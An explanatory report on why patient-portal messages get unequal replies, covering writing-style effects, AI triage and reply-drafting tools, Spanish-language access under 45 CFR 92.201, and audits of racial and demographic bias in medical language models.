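| Feature of the message | Share with a reply from the intended clinician |
|---|---|
| No greeting | 25.7% |
| Opens with the clinician's last name | 38.7% |
| 4 to 25 words | 21.0% |
| 101 to 200 words | about 43% |
| More than 200 words | 49.7% |
| Contains "please" | 26.8% |
| Does not contain "please" | 33.8% |

The figure for 101 to 200 words comes from StudyFinds' *Ghosted By Your Doctor?* (2026), which also reports that the style patterns held across medical topics. Messages with question marks, exclamation marks or positive wording were more likely to get a reply from the intended clinician. Messages that expressed frustration or sadness were slightly less likely to get one.

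NBC Palm Springs' *How You Write a Message to Your Doctor Could Affect Who Responds* (2026) reports that messages using the clinician's first name were the most likely to get that clinician's reply, and nearly twice as likely as messages with no greeting. Formality therefore does not fit the pattern well. Politeness does not fit it well either, given the result for "please", but the "please" comparison is unadjusted, and many of those messages may have been refill requests, which doctors rarely need to answer. Only 19.6% of refill requests got a reply from the intended clinician, compared with 50.2% of messages about blood pressure.

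Medical Economics reports that reply rates were highest for messages written at a sixth- to ninth-grade level, while epocrates reports that reading level made no difference. Both could be right if reply rates rise and then fall as reading level increases, with no overall trend.

The greeting may not be the most important factor in the gap between Black and White patients, though it got most of the publicity. Length and punctuation contributed to the gaps in every comparison, because patients from marginalized groups more often sent short messages without question or exclamation marks. The opening and sentiment contributed more in the comparisons by education and insurance. Even if the greeting has the effect it appears to have, teaching everyone to write "Dear Dr. Smith" could leave much of the racial gap in place.

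### Whether style causes the difference

Suppose two patients have the problem from the earlier example, dizziness after starting a blood pressure pill. One opens with "Dear Dr. Lee", explains that she has felt dizzy since Tuesday, mostly when she stands up, and asks whether to keep taking the pill. The other types "dizzy since tues, new pill". If the nurse forwards only the first message to the doctor, the way the patients wrote has determined who answers them. But the second message also contains less information. It doesn't mention standing up or ask a question, so a nurse could reasonably write back for details before involving the doctor. The study treats word count and question marks as style, but they also partly measure content.

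Tang told CNN that a longer message may indicate a more complicated or specific problem, which triage staff are more likely to escalate. Sorting messages into 20 topics does little to rule out this explanation. A message about one slightly high reading and a message about a week of dangerous ones would both fall under blood pressure, but the second patient has more to write.

A patient who greets the doctor by her first name has probably known her for years, and the doctor may answer because of that relationship rather than the greeting itself. The model adjusts for earlier use of care, but a patient who has visited a clinic many times may still not know any one doctor well. The replies patients receive could also change how they write over time. Patients whose doctors write back may learn to send long, friendly messages, while patients who always hear from a nurse may stop addressing the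 doctor.

The researchers acknowledge that their cross-sectional study cannot establish that style caused the difference, because it only observed existing messages. They argue that an unmeasured cause is less likely because the pattern held across topics and patient groups. That consistency is evidence against explanations specific to one topic, such as an unusual number of refill requests from one group, but it is weaker evidence against complexity as an explanation, because complicated problems would produce longer messages within every topic.

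Still, style probably has some effect. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds*, Tang notes that triage staff must judge urgency and complexity quickly. A nurse with little other information is likely to take a careful, detailed message more seriously than a fragment. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.8 points are the part of the gap associated with style, and changing the style of the messages might remove less than that.

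Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that presents one clinical problem in several styles, with the same facts in each, and records which versions triage nurses forward. They could also compare practices that use a shared pool with practices where messages go straight to the doctor. If style matters only where a nurse reads first, triage is the likely cause. If it matters just as much without triage, doctors are responding to the style, or to something that goes with it.

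The study also covers a single academic system where White patients sent 83% of the threads, and it misses unrecorded answers given by phone or in person. If staff phone patients for more details when their messages are very short, those messages will appear to get fewer replies than they do.

"I want to be cautious not to victim-blame here," Tang told CNN, adding that the best remedy is to improve the system that handles the messages. A nurse who forwards whatever looks detailed and specific can produce a racial gap even while applying the same standard to everyone. Under that standard, a patient who writes a short message about a serious problem is less likely to have it forwarded.

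### How a triage model could learn the same cues

A health system that wants software to decide which messages a doctor should see could train it on past messages and the record of which ones the doctor answered. The model would pick up any feature that predicts an answer. At Mass General Brigham, messages that greeted the doctor by last name had a 13-point higher chance of a reply. Removing race from the data would not prevent this, because the greeting, length and punctuation are all in the text. The software would apply the pattern to every message, without a nurse to notice when a short one sounds worrying.

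The risk depends on what the model learns to predict. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, trained language models to choose the more urgent of two patient messages, so that software could sort a clinician's inbox. For real messages from a US hospital, they inferred urgency from the clinician's reply. Another language model rated each reply on a six-level scale, from advice to seek emergency care (level 1) to no need for medical attention (level 6). Urgency inferred this way is a better target than who replied or how fast, because it reflects the clinician's judgment after reading the message.

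Past handling can still affect the labels. A message without a reply has no label, so the models never learn from messages that clinics ignored. The researchers also removed messages whose replies didn't clearly fit a level. This probably excluded messages when the reply only asked for more details, and short messages tend to get such replies. If a clinician underestimated the seriousness of a problem described in a terse message and recommended rest, the label would contain the same mistake.

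The best model chose the more urgent message in 77% of the real pairs, up from 68% before the extra training. It was right for 92% of pairs four or more urgency levels apart, but only 72% of pairs one level apart. Writing style could most easily change the model's choice in these close cases. Gatto and colleagues briefly examined how accuracy varied with the patient's age and gender, and recommend a fuller check for groups whose urgency the models over- or underestimate before clinics use them. They also warn that a low-ranked message could stay at the bottom of the inbox as new ones arrive, and suggest accounting for how long it has already waited.

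One alternative is to have clinicians judge messages specifically for this purpose, without reference to what happened to the messages. Gatto and colleagues did this with two sets of 30 invented messages. Triage nurses and physicians compared every pair within each set, which is labor-intensive because each set has 435 pairs. Their judgments could also reflect writing style, unless someone deliberately varies the style.

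Another option is to train on messages that a language model has invented and labelled. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a small triage model trained this way that outperformed a general model working from instructions alone. But the test messages were also synthetic, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle real patients' writing. Gatto and colleagues wrote their invented messages by hand because language models struggled to match patients' tone and style. This mismatch is a serious weakness in training data for a triage model that must not penalize unusual or abrupt writing.

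Epocrates suggests that AI will either learn the style pattern or filter it out. But a tool that only drafts replies may do neither, because the nurse still sees the original message, including whether it has a greeting.

### Summaries, forms and follow-up questions

The researchers propose that AI could summarize the clinical content of a message and leave out irrelevant stylistic details. For the patient who wrote to Dr. Lee, a triage nurse would see something like "New blood pressure pill; dizzy since Tuesday, mostly on standing; asks whether to continue." If the nurse worked from the summary, the greeting and friendly tone would no longer affect the decision.

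A summary of the other patient's message would read "New pill; dizzy since Tuesday." It would be tidier than the original but just as incomplete, because software cannot safely add a symptom the patient left out. Since length contributed to every gap in the study, summaries alone would probably leave part of the style effect in place. They could also do harm if the software dropped a detail that sounded like chatter, such as a remark that the patient nearly fell in the shower.

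Structured forms would deal with missing information earlier. A portal could ask for the symptom, when it began, any new medication and what the patient wants to know, so that the nurse would see these details in the same order in every message, without an opening line. The technology is ordinary, and PCC's *Configure Your Patient Portal Message Templates* describes three optional templates in its record software that practices can use as they are or customize. But no published trial of such forms seems to have compared replies between patient groups, and the 2026 study did not test such a form.

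A trial of a form would need to count the patients who give up on sending a message. Suppose the intended clinician answers 28% of a group's messages, and a form raises this to 29.8% by removing the whole 1.8-point style effect. If the form also deters 6 of every 100 people who would have written, the clinician answers 29.8% of 94 messages, or about 28, as before. The response gap would look smaller, but the group would get no more replies from the intended clinician. A long form in English would be especially likely to deter people who already write less.

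Follow-up questions could be less of a burden, because the software asks only about what is missing from the message. Liu, Wright and colleagues tested this idea at Vanderbilt in *Using large language model to guide patients* (2024), using seven real messages that had led to back-and-forth. One was a 13-word request for a prescription for a "very bad UTI" (urinary tract infection). Three versions of the software, using models that are now old, generated questions for the patient to answer before sending the message. Five physicians rated these questions and the care team's actual questions from 1 to 5, without knowing the source of each.

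The care team's questions scored 1.9 for completeness, against 4.1 for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They scored higher for clarity, at 4.2 against 3.1 for GPT-4. For a patient with pain under the ribs, the care team had asked two short questions, while GPT-4 with a longer prompt produced eight, including one about jaundice and light-colored stool. Questions from a model trained on Vanderbilt's own messages were as clear as the care team's and more complete (2.8), though less complete than GPT-4's. No patients took part, so physicians were guessing what patients would find easy to answer, and Liu and colleagues did not measure any effect on care. They planned to add such questions to Vanderbilt's portal next and study the effect on clinicians and patients.

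Newer models still have this difficulty. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, three GPT-6 models scored between 9 and 12 points higher on health tasks with a receptive, well-informed patient than with another type of patient. In one pair of conversations, the well-informed patient volunteered medical history that the other patient left out. GPT-6 Sol kept to the point, as the other patient asked, but did not recover some of that history. *PersonaChatBench* suggests that assistants briefly explain why a question matters and then ask only a few questions. The same approach would suit patient portals, where such questions matter most for the patients who write least.

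Tang has raised the possibility that AI could also help patients write their messages. Everyone's messages might then have a greeting and complete sentences, but patients would still be the ones who have to adapt. The gap could widen if mainly educated, well-insured patients used it. If everyone used it, nurses would have more text to read, and a message's length would no longer be a useful sign of a complicated problem.

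Clinics can also change triage without new software. BlackDoctor.pro's *How Patient Portal Communication May Contribute to Health Disparities for Black Patients* recommends consistent criteria for which messages need a clinician, and regular checks of response rates by group. This need not add much work for doctors. At Mass General Brigham, closing the 1.8 points for Black patients would have taken about 2,400 more replies from intended clinicians over three years, or 0.2% of the roughly 1.16 million threads they answered. Including the other groups would raise the total, and about half of the gap for Black patients would still remain.

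## Which messages get a draft, and what happens in other languages

When Stanford piloted Epic's drafting tool in the summer of 2023, a quarter of the messages that clinicians answered had no draft. Most of these fell under rules that kept certain kinds of message from the model, and such rules affect some patients far more than others.

### The Stanford pilot

The pilot ran for five weeks, from July 10 to August 13, in primary care and in gastroenterology and hepatology. Attending physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, clinic nurses and clinical pharmacists took part unless they opted out, and the analysis covers 162 of them. The software did not draft replies to messages that were in a language other than English, had an attachment, or came from a proxy (someone with permission to write on the patient's behalf, such as a parent).

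| Messages that clinicians answered | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Draft available | 9,621 | 75% |
| No draft because of the rules | 2,596 | 20% |
| No draft for technical reasons | 627 | 5% |
| Total | 12,844 | 100% |

The technical failures came from limits on computing capacity and on how much text the model could handle.

When a draft was available, clinicians started from it 20% of the time on average. That average weights every clinician equally, including those who sent only a few replies. On average, clinicians sent 79.3 replies, had a draft for 59.4 of them and started from the draft in 8.6, or 14% of the available drafts and 11% of all replies. Draft use ranged from 11% among the four primary care nurses to 44% among the eight clinical pharmacists.

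The drafts did not save time. Clinicians took an average of 260 seconds per reply before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference small enough to be chance. This time was measured from when a clinician last opened a message to when they sent the reply. The pilot's outcomes did not include how long patients waited.

Clinicians nevertheless found the work less taxing. Their average task load score fell from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average work exhaustion score from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 73 of the 162 completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could account for part of the drop. The researchers suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing, even when it takes as long.

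They compared specialties and staff roles, but not groups of patients. The patients the rules excluded probably lost little in 2023, because the drafts saved no time and only about one reply in nine started from one. The rules matter more as drafts get better, because better drafts help only with the messages that the software covers.

### Who goes without a draft

The proxy rule mostly affects families. Parents send nearly every message in a pediatric clinic, so the same rule would eliminate almost all drafts there. Messages from adults who look after a parent with dementia or a disabled relative would also get no draft. Some caution is sensible because a draft for a proxy has to address the right person and must not reveal anything in the record that the proxy has no right to see.

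The rule applies only to people who use formal proxy access. If a daughter logs in with her mother's password, the software cannot tell them apart, so the daughter's message gets a draft addressed to her mother.

If a patient sends a photo of a rash with the words "is this normal?", a draft based on the words alone would be useless. The rule against drafting replies to messages with attachments probably excludes more messages in dermatology than in most other specialties. It could also exclude more messages from patients who send a picture because they find it hard to describe a symptom in writing, but the pilot did not examine who sends attachments.

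An English-only rule may exclude few messages overall but nearly everything that some patients write. At Mass General Brigham, about 1% of threads were in a language other than English. An English-only rule there would leave every message in Spanish without a draft, but it would lower overall coverage by only about one percentage point, which a manager who tracked only the overall figure would hardly notice.

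The rules also overlap. If a mother writes in Spanish about her son's rash and attaches a photo, all three rules exclude her message, so lifting only one of them would not get her a draft.

### Preferred language and the language of the message

That 1% refers to messages, not patients. A patient's preferred language is recorded at registration, and patients can write in a different one.

Under Stanford's rule, a patient whose record lists Spanish but who writes in English gets an English draft. This works if she is bilingual, but if she wrote her message in Spanish and used a translation tool, she will have to translate the reply back. The clinic sees a message in good English and has no particular reason to suspect that she can't read the answer.

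A rule based on the preferred language in the registration record would make a different mistake by withholding drafts from messages written in English. Suppose Spanish-preferring patients send 100 messages, 60 in Spanish and 40 in English. A rule based on the language of the message leaves 60 without a draft, while one based on preferred language leaves all 100 without one, including those from bilingual patients who would have been happy with an English reply. Short messages can cause errors under either rule. "Necesito refill de metformin" is Spanish with two English words, and language-detection software could classify it either way.

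The 1% figure is a poor reason for a hospital to leave out Spanish, because a small number of messages doesn't necessarily mean a small need. About 28.5 million people in the United States aged five and older, roughly one in eleven, had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Many Spanish-preferring patients never write, and some who do may write in English because they expect an English-speaking reader. At a safety-net system such as Boston Medical Center, an English-only tool could miss a much larger share of what patients need to ask.

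Drafting doesn't depend on English, since patients at the Dutch hospital mentioned earlier presumably wrote in Dutch. There seems to be no public count of the US health systems that have dropped the English-only rule since 2023, or of the languages each one has enabled. A vendor's model may write good Spanish while a clinic's settings still exclude the language.

It is also unclear how many safety-net clinics have a drafting tool. Most deployments with published results are at large academic systems such as Stanford, the Mayo Clinic and Emory. The Stanford researchers warned that generating drafts for millions of messages could be expensive, and a clinic also needs staff to configure and check the tool. If safety-net clinics get the tool last, many Spanish-speaking patients will go without drafts even if the software supports Spanish.

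### How Spanish-speaking caregivers read the portal now

For *Understanding language barriers within patient portals* (2026), Tse, Squires and colleagues interviewed 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers at Stanford's pediatric network between June and December 2023, a period that overlapped with the drafting pilot in Stanford's adult clinics. Of the Spanish-speaking patients there, 55% had activated their portal accounts, compared with 86% of English-speaking patients. The portal has Spanish menus and families can send messages in Spanish, but it does not automatically translate free text such as clinical notes, reports and medication instructions.

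Each caregiver had a child under 12 with a chronic condition and already used an active account, so the interviews leave out families who never started using one. Fifteen of the 20 caregivers had not finished high school, and 17 read English "not well" or "not at all".

Fourteen caregivers used online translation tools. One opened the portal's messages on one phone and used a second phone to photograph the screen and translate the picture. Another put information about their son's liver into a translator and understood from the result that he had something very serious. The translator had made an error, which the caregiver discovered only after much worry and further searching.

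Ten caregivers often asked their children or other relatives to translate. One caregiver's son struggled with medication names. Another's daughter would look at a notification and say it was just a reminder, although the caregiver considered every notification necessary. The daughter was summarizing rather than translating, so she was deciding which information her parent needed.

All 20 wanted the portal to translate text for them, and some suggested a button. They would then no longer need the second phone, but a button can run the same kind of software, so it would not by itself prevent another error like the one about the liver.

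AI drafts in English could add to these families' work if they make replies longer. Eight of the 11 comments about draft length in the Stanford pilot were negative. A wordy draft may only annoy a clinician who reads English easily, but it gives a parent who has to photograph and translate it more text to decipher and more places where the translation can go wrong.

### Three ways to answer a message in Spanish

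Suppose the patient with the new blood pressure pill writes in Spanish that she has felt "mareada" since Tuesday and asks whether to keep taking the pill. The clinic could have the model draft a reply in Spanish, have it draft in English and then translate, or send a reply in English.

| Option | What can go wrong | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft in Spanish | The clinician approves advice that they cannot read | A clinician qualified to work in Spanish |
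| Draft in English, then translate | The model misreads her message, the translation changes the advice, or the review causes delay | The clinician checks the medicine and a qualified translator checks the Spanish |
| Send English | She misunderstands the reply or cannot read it | Nobody at the clinic sees her translation |

Drafting in Spanish works best when the clinician is bilingual, because one person can then compare the patient's words, the record and the reply, and edit the text the patient will receive. A clinician who doesn't read Spanish can still send the draft, but can't meaningfully do the review that is supposed to make AI drafts safe.

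Some of these clinicians might use software to translate the Spanish draft back into English. This would catch gross errors, such as a reply about the wrong medication, but it is a weak check on subtler ones because translation software tends to produce fluent English even from awkward or ambiguous Spanish. If the clinician edits the English version, someone also has to make the same change in the Spanish.

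Drafting in English lets any clinician check the medical advice, provided the model understood the question. "Mareada" can mean dizzy or nauseated. If the patient means dizzy and the software chooses nauseated, the clinician will see a translated message and a sensible draft about nausea, with nothing to suggest a mistake. A translator who receives only the finished reply won't notice the mistake either, so the translator needs the original message too.

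The outgoing translation can then introduce its own errors. "Once" means eleven in Spanish, so if a tool left that word untranslated in the instruction to take a pill once a day, the patient could read it as eleven pills.

Human review of the translation takes time, and Spanish-preferring patients at Mass General Brigham already waited longer for replies. A clinic could save some of this time by having translators approve standard replies in advance, such as a confirmation that a refill has gone to the pharmacy. Staff would then need a translator only for replies that contain individual advice.

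An English reply is quickest for the clinic and may be exactly right for a bilingual patient. Other patients and their families have to translate it at home, with the same software the clinic has but no medical training and no access to the person who wrote the reply.

For this message, a phone call with an interpreter is probably better than any of the three. The nurse could ask right away whether the patient feels faint or sick, or has fallen.

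### How well models write in other languages

Research on medical machine translation gives some reason for optimism about Spanish. Tse and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report that Google Translate has had mixed accuracy on clinical free text, while some newer tools have performed about as well as professional translators in preliminary tests. Translation software does worse in languages with little training text, so a hospital that adds only Spanish could leave speakers of less common languages further behind.

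Very little of this research follows patients after they receive a translated or multilingual reply. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, reviewed 29 sources from 2020 to 2025 and found that such outcome studies of language models were largely absent. The review could have missed some, because it covered digital health broadly, included only sources in English, and relied on one person for most of the screening. Still, its search included terms for language models and limited English proficiency, so it should have found a large body of trials if one existed.

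*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison between languages, in this case English and Turkish. Ozcan and Allaf wrote 60 patient scenarios about topics such as bracket pain and the cost of treatment, and gave each one in both languages to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced 360 responses. Three orthodontists then scored the complete responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

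Forty-eight of Gemini's 60 Turkish responses broke off mid-response, which happened with no other combination of model and language. The researchers excluded those 48 and scored the remaining 312. The cause is uncertain because they had not recorded why each response ended, but the limit of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) should have been ample for responses that averaged 147 words.

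For Claude and GPT-4o, which completed everything in both languages, the overall score was 0.34 points lower in Turkish. The difference varied a lot between the six qualities:

| Quality | Points lower in Turkish |
|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.44 |
| Patient-centeredness | 0.38 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.32 |
| Safety | 0.12 |
| Personalization | 0.10 |

The gap was somewhat larger for GPT-4o (0.40 points) than for Claude (0.29). Gemini's complete Turkish responses also scored lower than its English ones, but only 12 of 60 were complete, so they are not a fair sample of its Turkish. Longer responses generally scored higher, and the Turkish ones were shorter, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

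The accuracy result deserves less weight than its size suggests. The orthodontists gave nearly all the responses a 4 or 5 for accuracy, and their statistical agreement about which were more accurate was close to zero. They agreed more about empathy, where the gap was largest. All three were based in Turkey and had trained in Turkish. They could see which language they were reading, and they may have noticed stiff or unnatural phrasing more readily in Turkish than in English.

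This experiment resembles the option of drafting directly in the patient's language, but without a medical record or a clinician to edit the result. Its findings may not apply to newer models or to Spanish, which has far more text for models to learn from. The truncated responses are a more practical concern, because advice about when to seek urgent care often comes last in a reply, and a clinician who doesn't read Turkish might not notice that it was missing. A hospital that tested its drafting tool only in English would not find this problem.

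### The federal rule on machine translation

US law already requires human review of many machine translations in health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in health programs that receive federal money. One of the regulations under it, 45 CFR 92.201, deals with language. The text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, current to July 20, 2026, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if any of these conditions holds:

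- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Advice about whether to keep taking a blood pressure pill clearly meets the accuracy condition, but a note that the clinic will be closed on Monday probably meets none of the conditions.

A nurse who speaks some Spanish may not be qualified to do the review. An employee's own claim to be proficient in the language is not enough, according to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, McDermott Will & Emery's summary of a letter to health care organizations from the civil rights office of the federal health department (HHS). The regulation also bars organizations from relying on unqualified staff to communicate with patients who have limited English, and from relying on a child to interpret except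 temporarily in an emergency. It doesn't govern what families do at home, but a clinic that keeps sending English replies to a parent it knows can't read them is leaving the translation to people it couldn't use in the exam room.

The regulation doesn't specify when the review must happen. According to McDermott Will & Emery, the HHS letter calls for it "as soon as practicable", which could allow an urgent translation to be sent first and checked afterwards. The letter itself repeats that language help must be both accurate and timely. These duties can conflict for a portal reply, since holding Friday's answer until a translator is available on Monday makes it more accurate but less timely. Sending first seems defensible when a delay is more dangerous than a likely error, but hard to defend for a routine change of dose.

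It is also debatable whether the review requirement covers a reply that the model writes directly in Spanish. Even if the model drew on English notes, in a narrow sense it has translated nothing, because the reply never existed in English. A hospital would be unwise to rely on this argument, since the general duty to provide accurate language assistance still applies and an unchecked reply poses the same risk to the patient either way.

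The review requirement, in section 92.201 of the 2024 rule, was still in force in late 2026. On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions of the rule insofar as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists the affected provisions, which do not include 92.201, and confirms that the rest of the rule is still in force. HHS announced at the same time that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination by national origin.

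Another legal route narrowed on July 23, 2026, when HHS announced a final rule ending "disparate-impact" liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such liability covers practices that treat everyone alike on paper but disadvantage one group. A drafting tool that skips every message not in English fits that description. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, concludes that people with such claims based on race, color or national origin now effectively have no recourse under Title VI. The review requirement in 92.201 has a different basis. It governs what hospitals do with a machine translation, so a violation shouldn't depend on statistics about which patients fare worse.

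Federal policy on language is still changing. In November 2026 the Justice Department published a memo about English as the official language for federal agency business, with comments due on January 11 (Williams, 2026, *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language*). A memo cannot amend a regulation, and hospitals are not federal agencies, but it may indicate how much effort the government will put into enforcing language requirements.

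## Whether the draft changes with the patient

The software can draft different replies to two patients who ask the same question in English, because the model receives much more text than the question. Some of that text indicates who the patient is, whether or not anyone at the hospital intended it to.

### How identity reaches the model

| Route | What the prompt might contain |
|---|---|
| Stated race or language | A field from the registration record, or a clinic note that opens "52-year-old Black woman" |
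| Name | The patient's name in the record or at the end of the message |
| Wording | Dialect, spelling, punctuation, or everyday words in place of medical terms |
| Insurance | A question about what Medicaid will cover |
| Last clinic note | Homelessness, psychiatric history, or a remark that the patient "claims" to be in pain |

Stanford's pilot put the patient's name and last clinic note into the prompt, so a model could still learn the patient's race if the race field were left out. The note may state it or let the model infer it. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models could tell patients' race from clinical notes that did not explicitly mention it.

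The clinic note also contains another clinician's opinion of the patient. "Claims to be in pain" expresses doubt, and "refuses to take his pills" assigns blame. A model that uses such a note could write a less warm reply or offer less help, and the clinician who checks the draft may not reopen the note to find out why.

Some systems search the record for passages related to the message, as the Mayo Clinic's own drafting tools did, so the patient's wording also affects what the software finds. If a patient writes "water pill", the search has to match that to a note about hydrochlorothiazide.

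### Reacting to a cue without being told the patient's race

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer to produce the next word. Ahsan and colleagues searched these numbers for the patient's gender and race in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used activation patching, which means they copied some of the numbers from one prompt into the processing of another and checked whether the output changed.

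The researchers first had the model invent patients with multiple sclerosis. Women made up 94% of these patients, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers then inserted the numbers the model had computed for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" where the model was processing the name of the disease. When they multiplied those numbers by two or more, every invented patient was a man. Numbers from the word "prostate" in "prostate cancer" had the same effect, although that word only implies a gender.

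Race was more spread out across the model and harder to change, but it still affected a clinical answer. The researchers took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 8.25 percentage points more often with the numbers for "Black" inserted than with the numbers for "White", though the difference varied considerably between the four phrasings of the question. When the prompt stated the race in words, the difference was 4.3 points.

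A model can therefore represent something like a patient's race internally and answer differently because of it, even if the summary never mentions race. But the researchers inserted the race themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would infer race from an ordinary message.

Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, come closer to that question. They gave models transcripts in which people acted out a chat with a new neighbor or a complaint to a landlord, and asked for the speaker's race. GPT-4 was correct 75% of the time for the first scene and 79% for the second, where chance was 50%. Llama 3 was correct about 60% of the time, and in one case its explanation cited "ain't" and "gonna" as evidence. A sociolinguist consulted by the researchers judged Llama 3's reasoning about dialect incorrect.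 Claude 3 declined to guess, so the test doesn't show whether it could infer race.

Portal messages are short, so they give a model less information. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), two samples of real patient messages averaged 69 and 83 words. The patient's name and the clinic note could make up for the missing information.

As with a triage model, hiding the patient's race from a drafting model would not be enough to prevent disparities. The model could still write less detailed replies to messages without medical terms, and one group may use such terms less often.

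Stating the patient's demographics doesn't reliably reduce disparities either. Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict from hospital notes whether patients had a low risk of dying within a year. Llama 3 predicted a low risk 8.3 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients, and the gap grew to 17.6 points when the prompt stated the demographics. For Claude 3, the gap shrank from 11.5 points to 6.4 when they were stated.

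### Changing only the stated race

Researchers usually test whether a draft changes with the patient by using a counterfactual pair, two versions of one message or case that differ only in a feature such as the patient's race or name. *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2025) used four versions of each of 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV, changing only the patient's race to African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B wrote discharge instructions for all 400 versions.

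The researchers compared the instructions for tone (positive or negative), subjectivity, reading level, common words and the number of named things, such as organizations or products. They found no major differences. One test, of named things in GPT-4's text, was barely significant (P = .047), but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

Discharge instructions, like portal replies, explain to a patient what to do next, so this evidence is relevant and fairly reassuring about tone and reading level. But tone and reading level are poor measures of the advice itself. "Call us today if you have a fever" and "Call us soon if you have a fever" would get almost the same scores, but a patient with a weakened immune system could be harmed by following the second. A missing warning or a wrong dose might not change the scores either.

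The study could also have missed small differences in the features it did measure. It compared the averages of the four racial groups instead of comparing the versions of each encounter with one another. Instructions vary a lot from one encounter to the next, which can hide a small, consistent effect of race. Hanna and colleagues warn that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences.

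Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, found that the readability and length of AI answers differed by the patient's ethnic group. They had Llama 3 8B answer 42,000 medical questions from 84 invented patient profiles, which combined four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups. Answers for American Indian or Alaska Native profiles and for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander profiles consistently had the highest reading grade levels. They were also among the longest, as were answers for Black profiles. Answers for White, Asian and Hispanic profiles were the shortest.

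The studies may disagree partly because Hanna and colleagues included no Indigenous patients, but the *Dr. Bias* result for Black profiles still conflicts with theirs. *Dr. Bias* is the weaker test because each profile got its own set of generated questions, and the paper reports only statistically significant differences. Its reading grades are also implausible, averaging 22.5 for male profiles and 24.6 for intersex profiles. Those grades are far beyond a college degree, perhaps because the formula treated long lists as single sentences.

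Two older results concern text closer to a reply than to a diagnosis. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to different reading levels depending on the stated race. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, GPT-3.5 wrote reports on 200 patients whose race the researchers varied. Sixteen of the reports showed bias in how the model rephrased the patient's information. For example, it added a safari trip in South Africa to reports on Black male patients whose records mentioned no such trip. A drafting tool also restates a patient's history, so it could add similar inventions to a reply. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so this result is useful mainly for deciding what to check for and is weaker evidence of what current models do.

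### Audits of pain treatment, triage and palliative care

Larger audits mostly test a model's decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models that a hospital could run itself. Each model rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. The case stayed the same while the patient's race and sex changed. In half of the tests, only the patient's name and pronouns suggested their race and sex.

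None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is less precise. An earlier part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

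The choice of model affected the responses far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the configuration, the White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Switching models could therefore change a hospital's advice to all its patients by much more than any racial difference this audit detected.

The models answered in a fixed format of a number, a choice and a short explanation. Young and Matthews stored the explanations, the part of the output most like a portal reply, but did not analyze them. The audit also leaves out dialect. A test with labels and names can't substitute for a dialect test, because different cues for the same group can affect a model differently. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts, some of which asked for health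 advice, and found that the size and even the direction of the bias varied with the cue.

Other audits that Young and Matthews review had conflicting results. In one, GPT-4 and Gemini assessed pain in 40 real hospital cases, and race and sex made no difference. In another, demographic labels changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. But models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. In a separate study, six models changed their decisions between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time when given identical prompts again. Without such a baseline for the exam questions, we cannot tell how much of the 20.3% came from the labels.

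An audit of emergency triage found that models harmfully changed patients' priority if the case mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not if it mentioned race, language or insurance. Another audit found that even a single sentence of stigmatizing language shifted models toward less aggressive treatment. A model drafting portal replies would get most of this information from the clinic note. If clinicians write such descriptions more often about some groups of patients, the drafts could differ by race even if the word "Black" had no effect.

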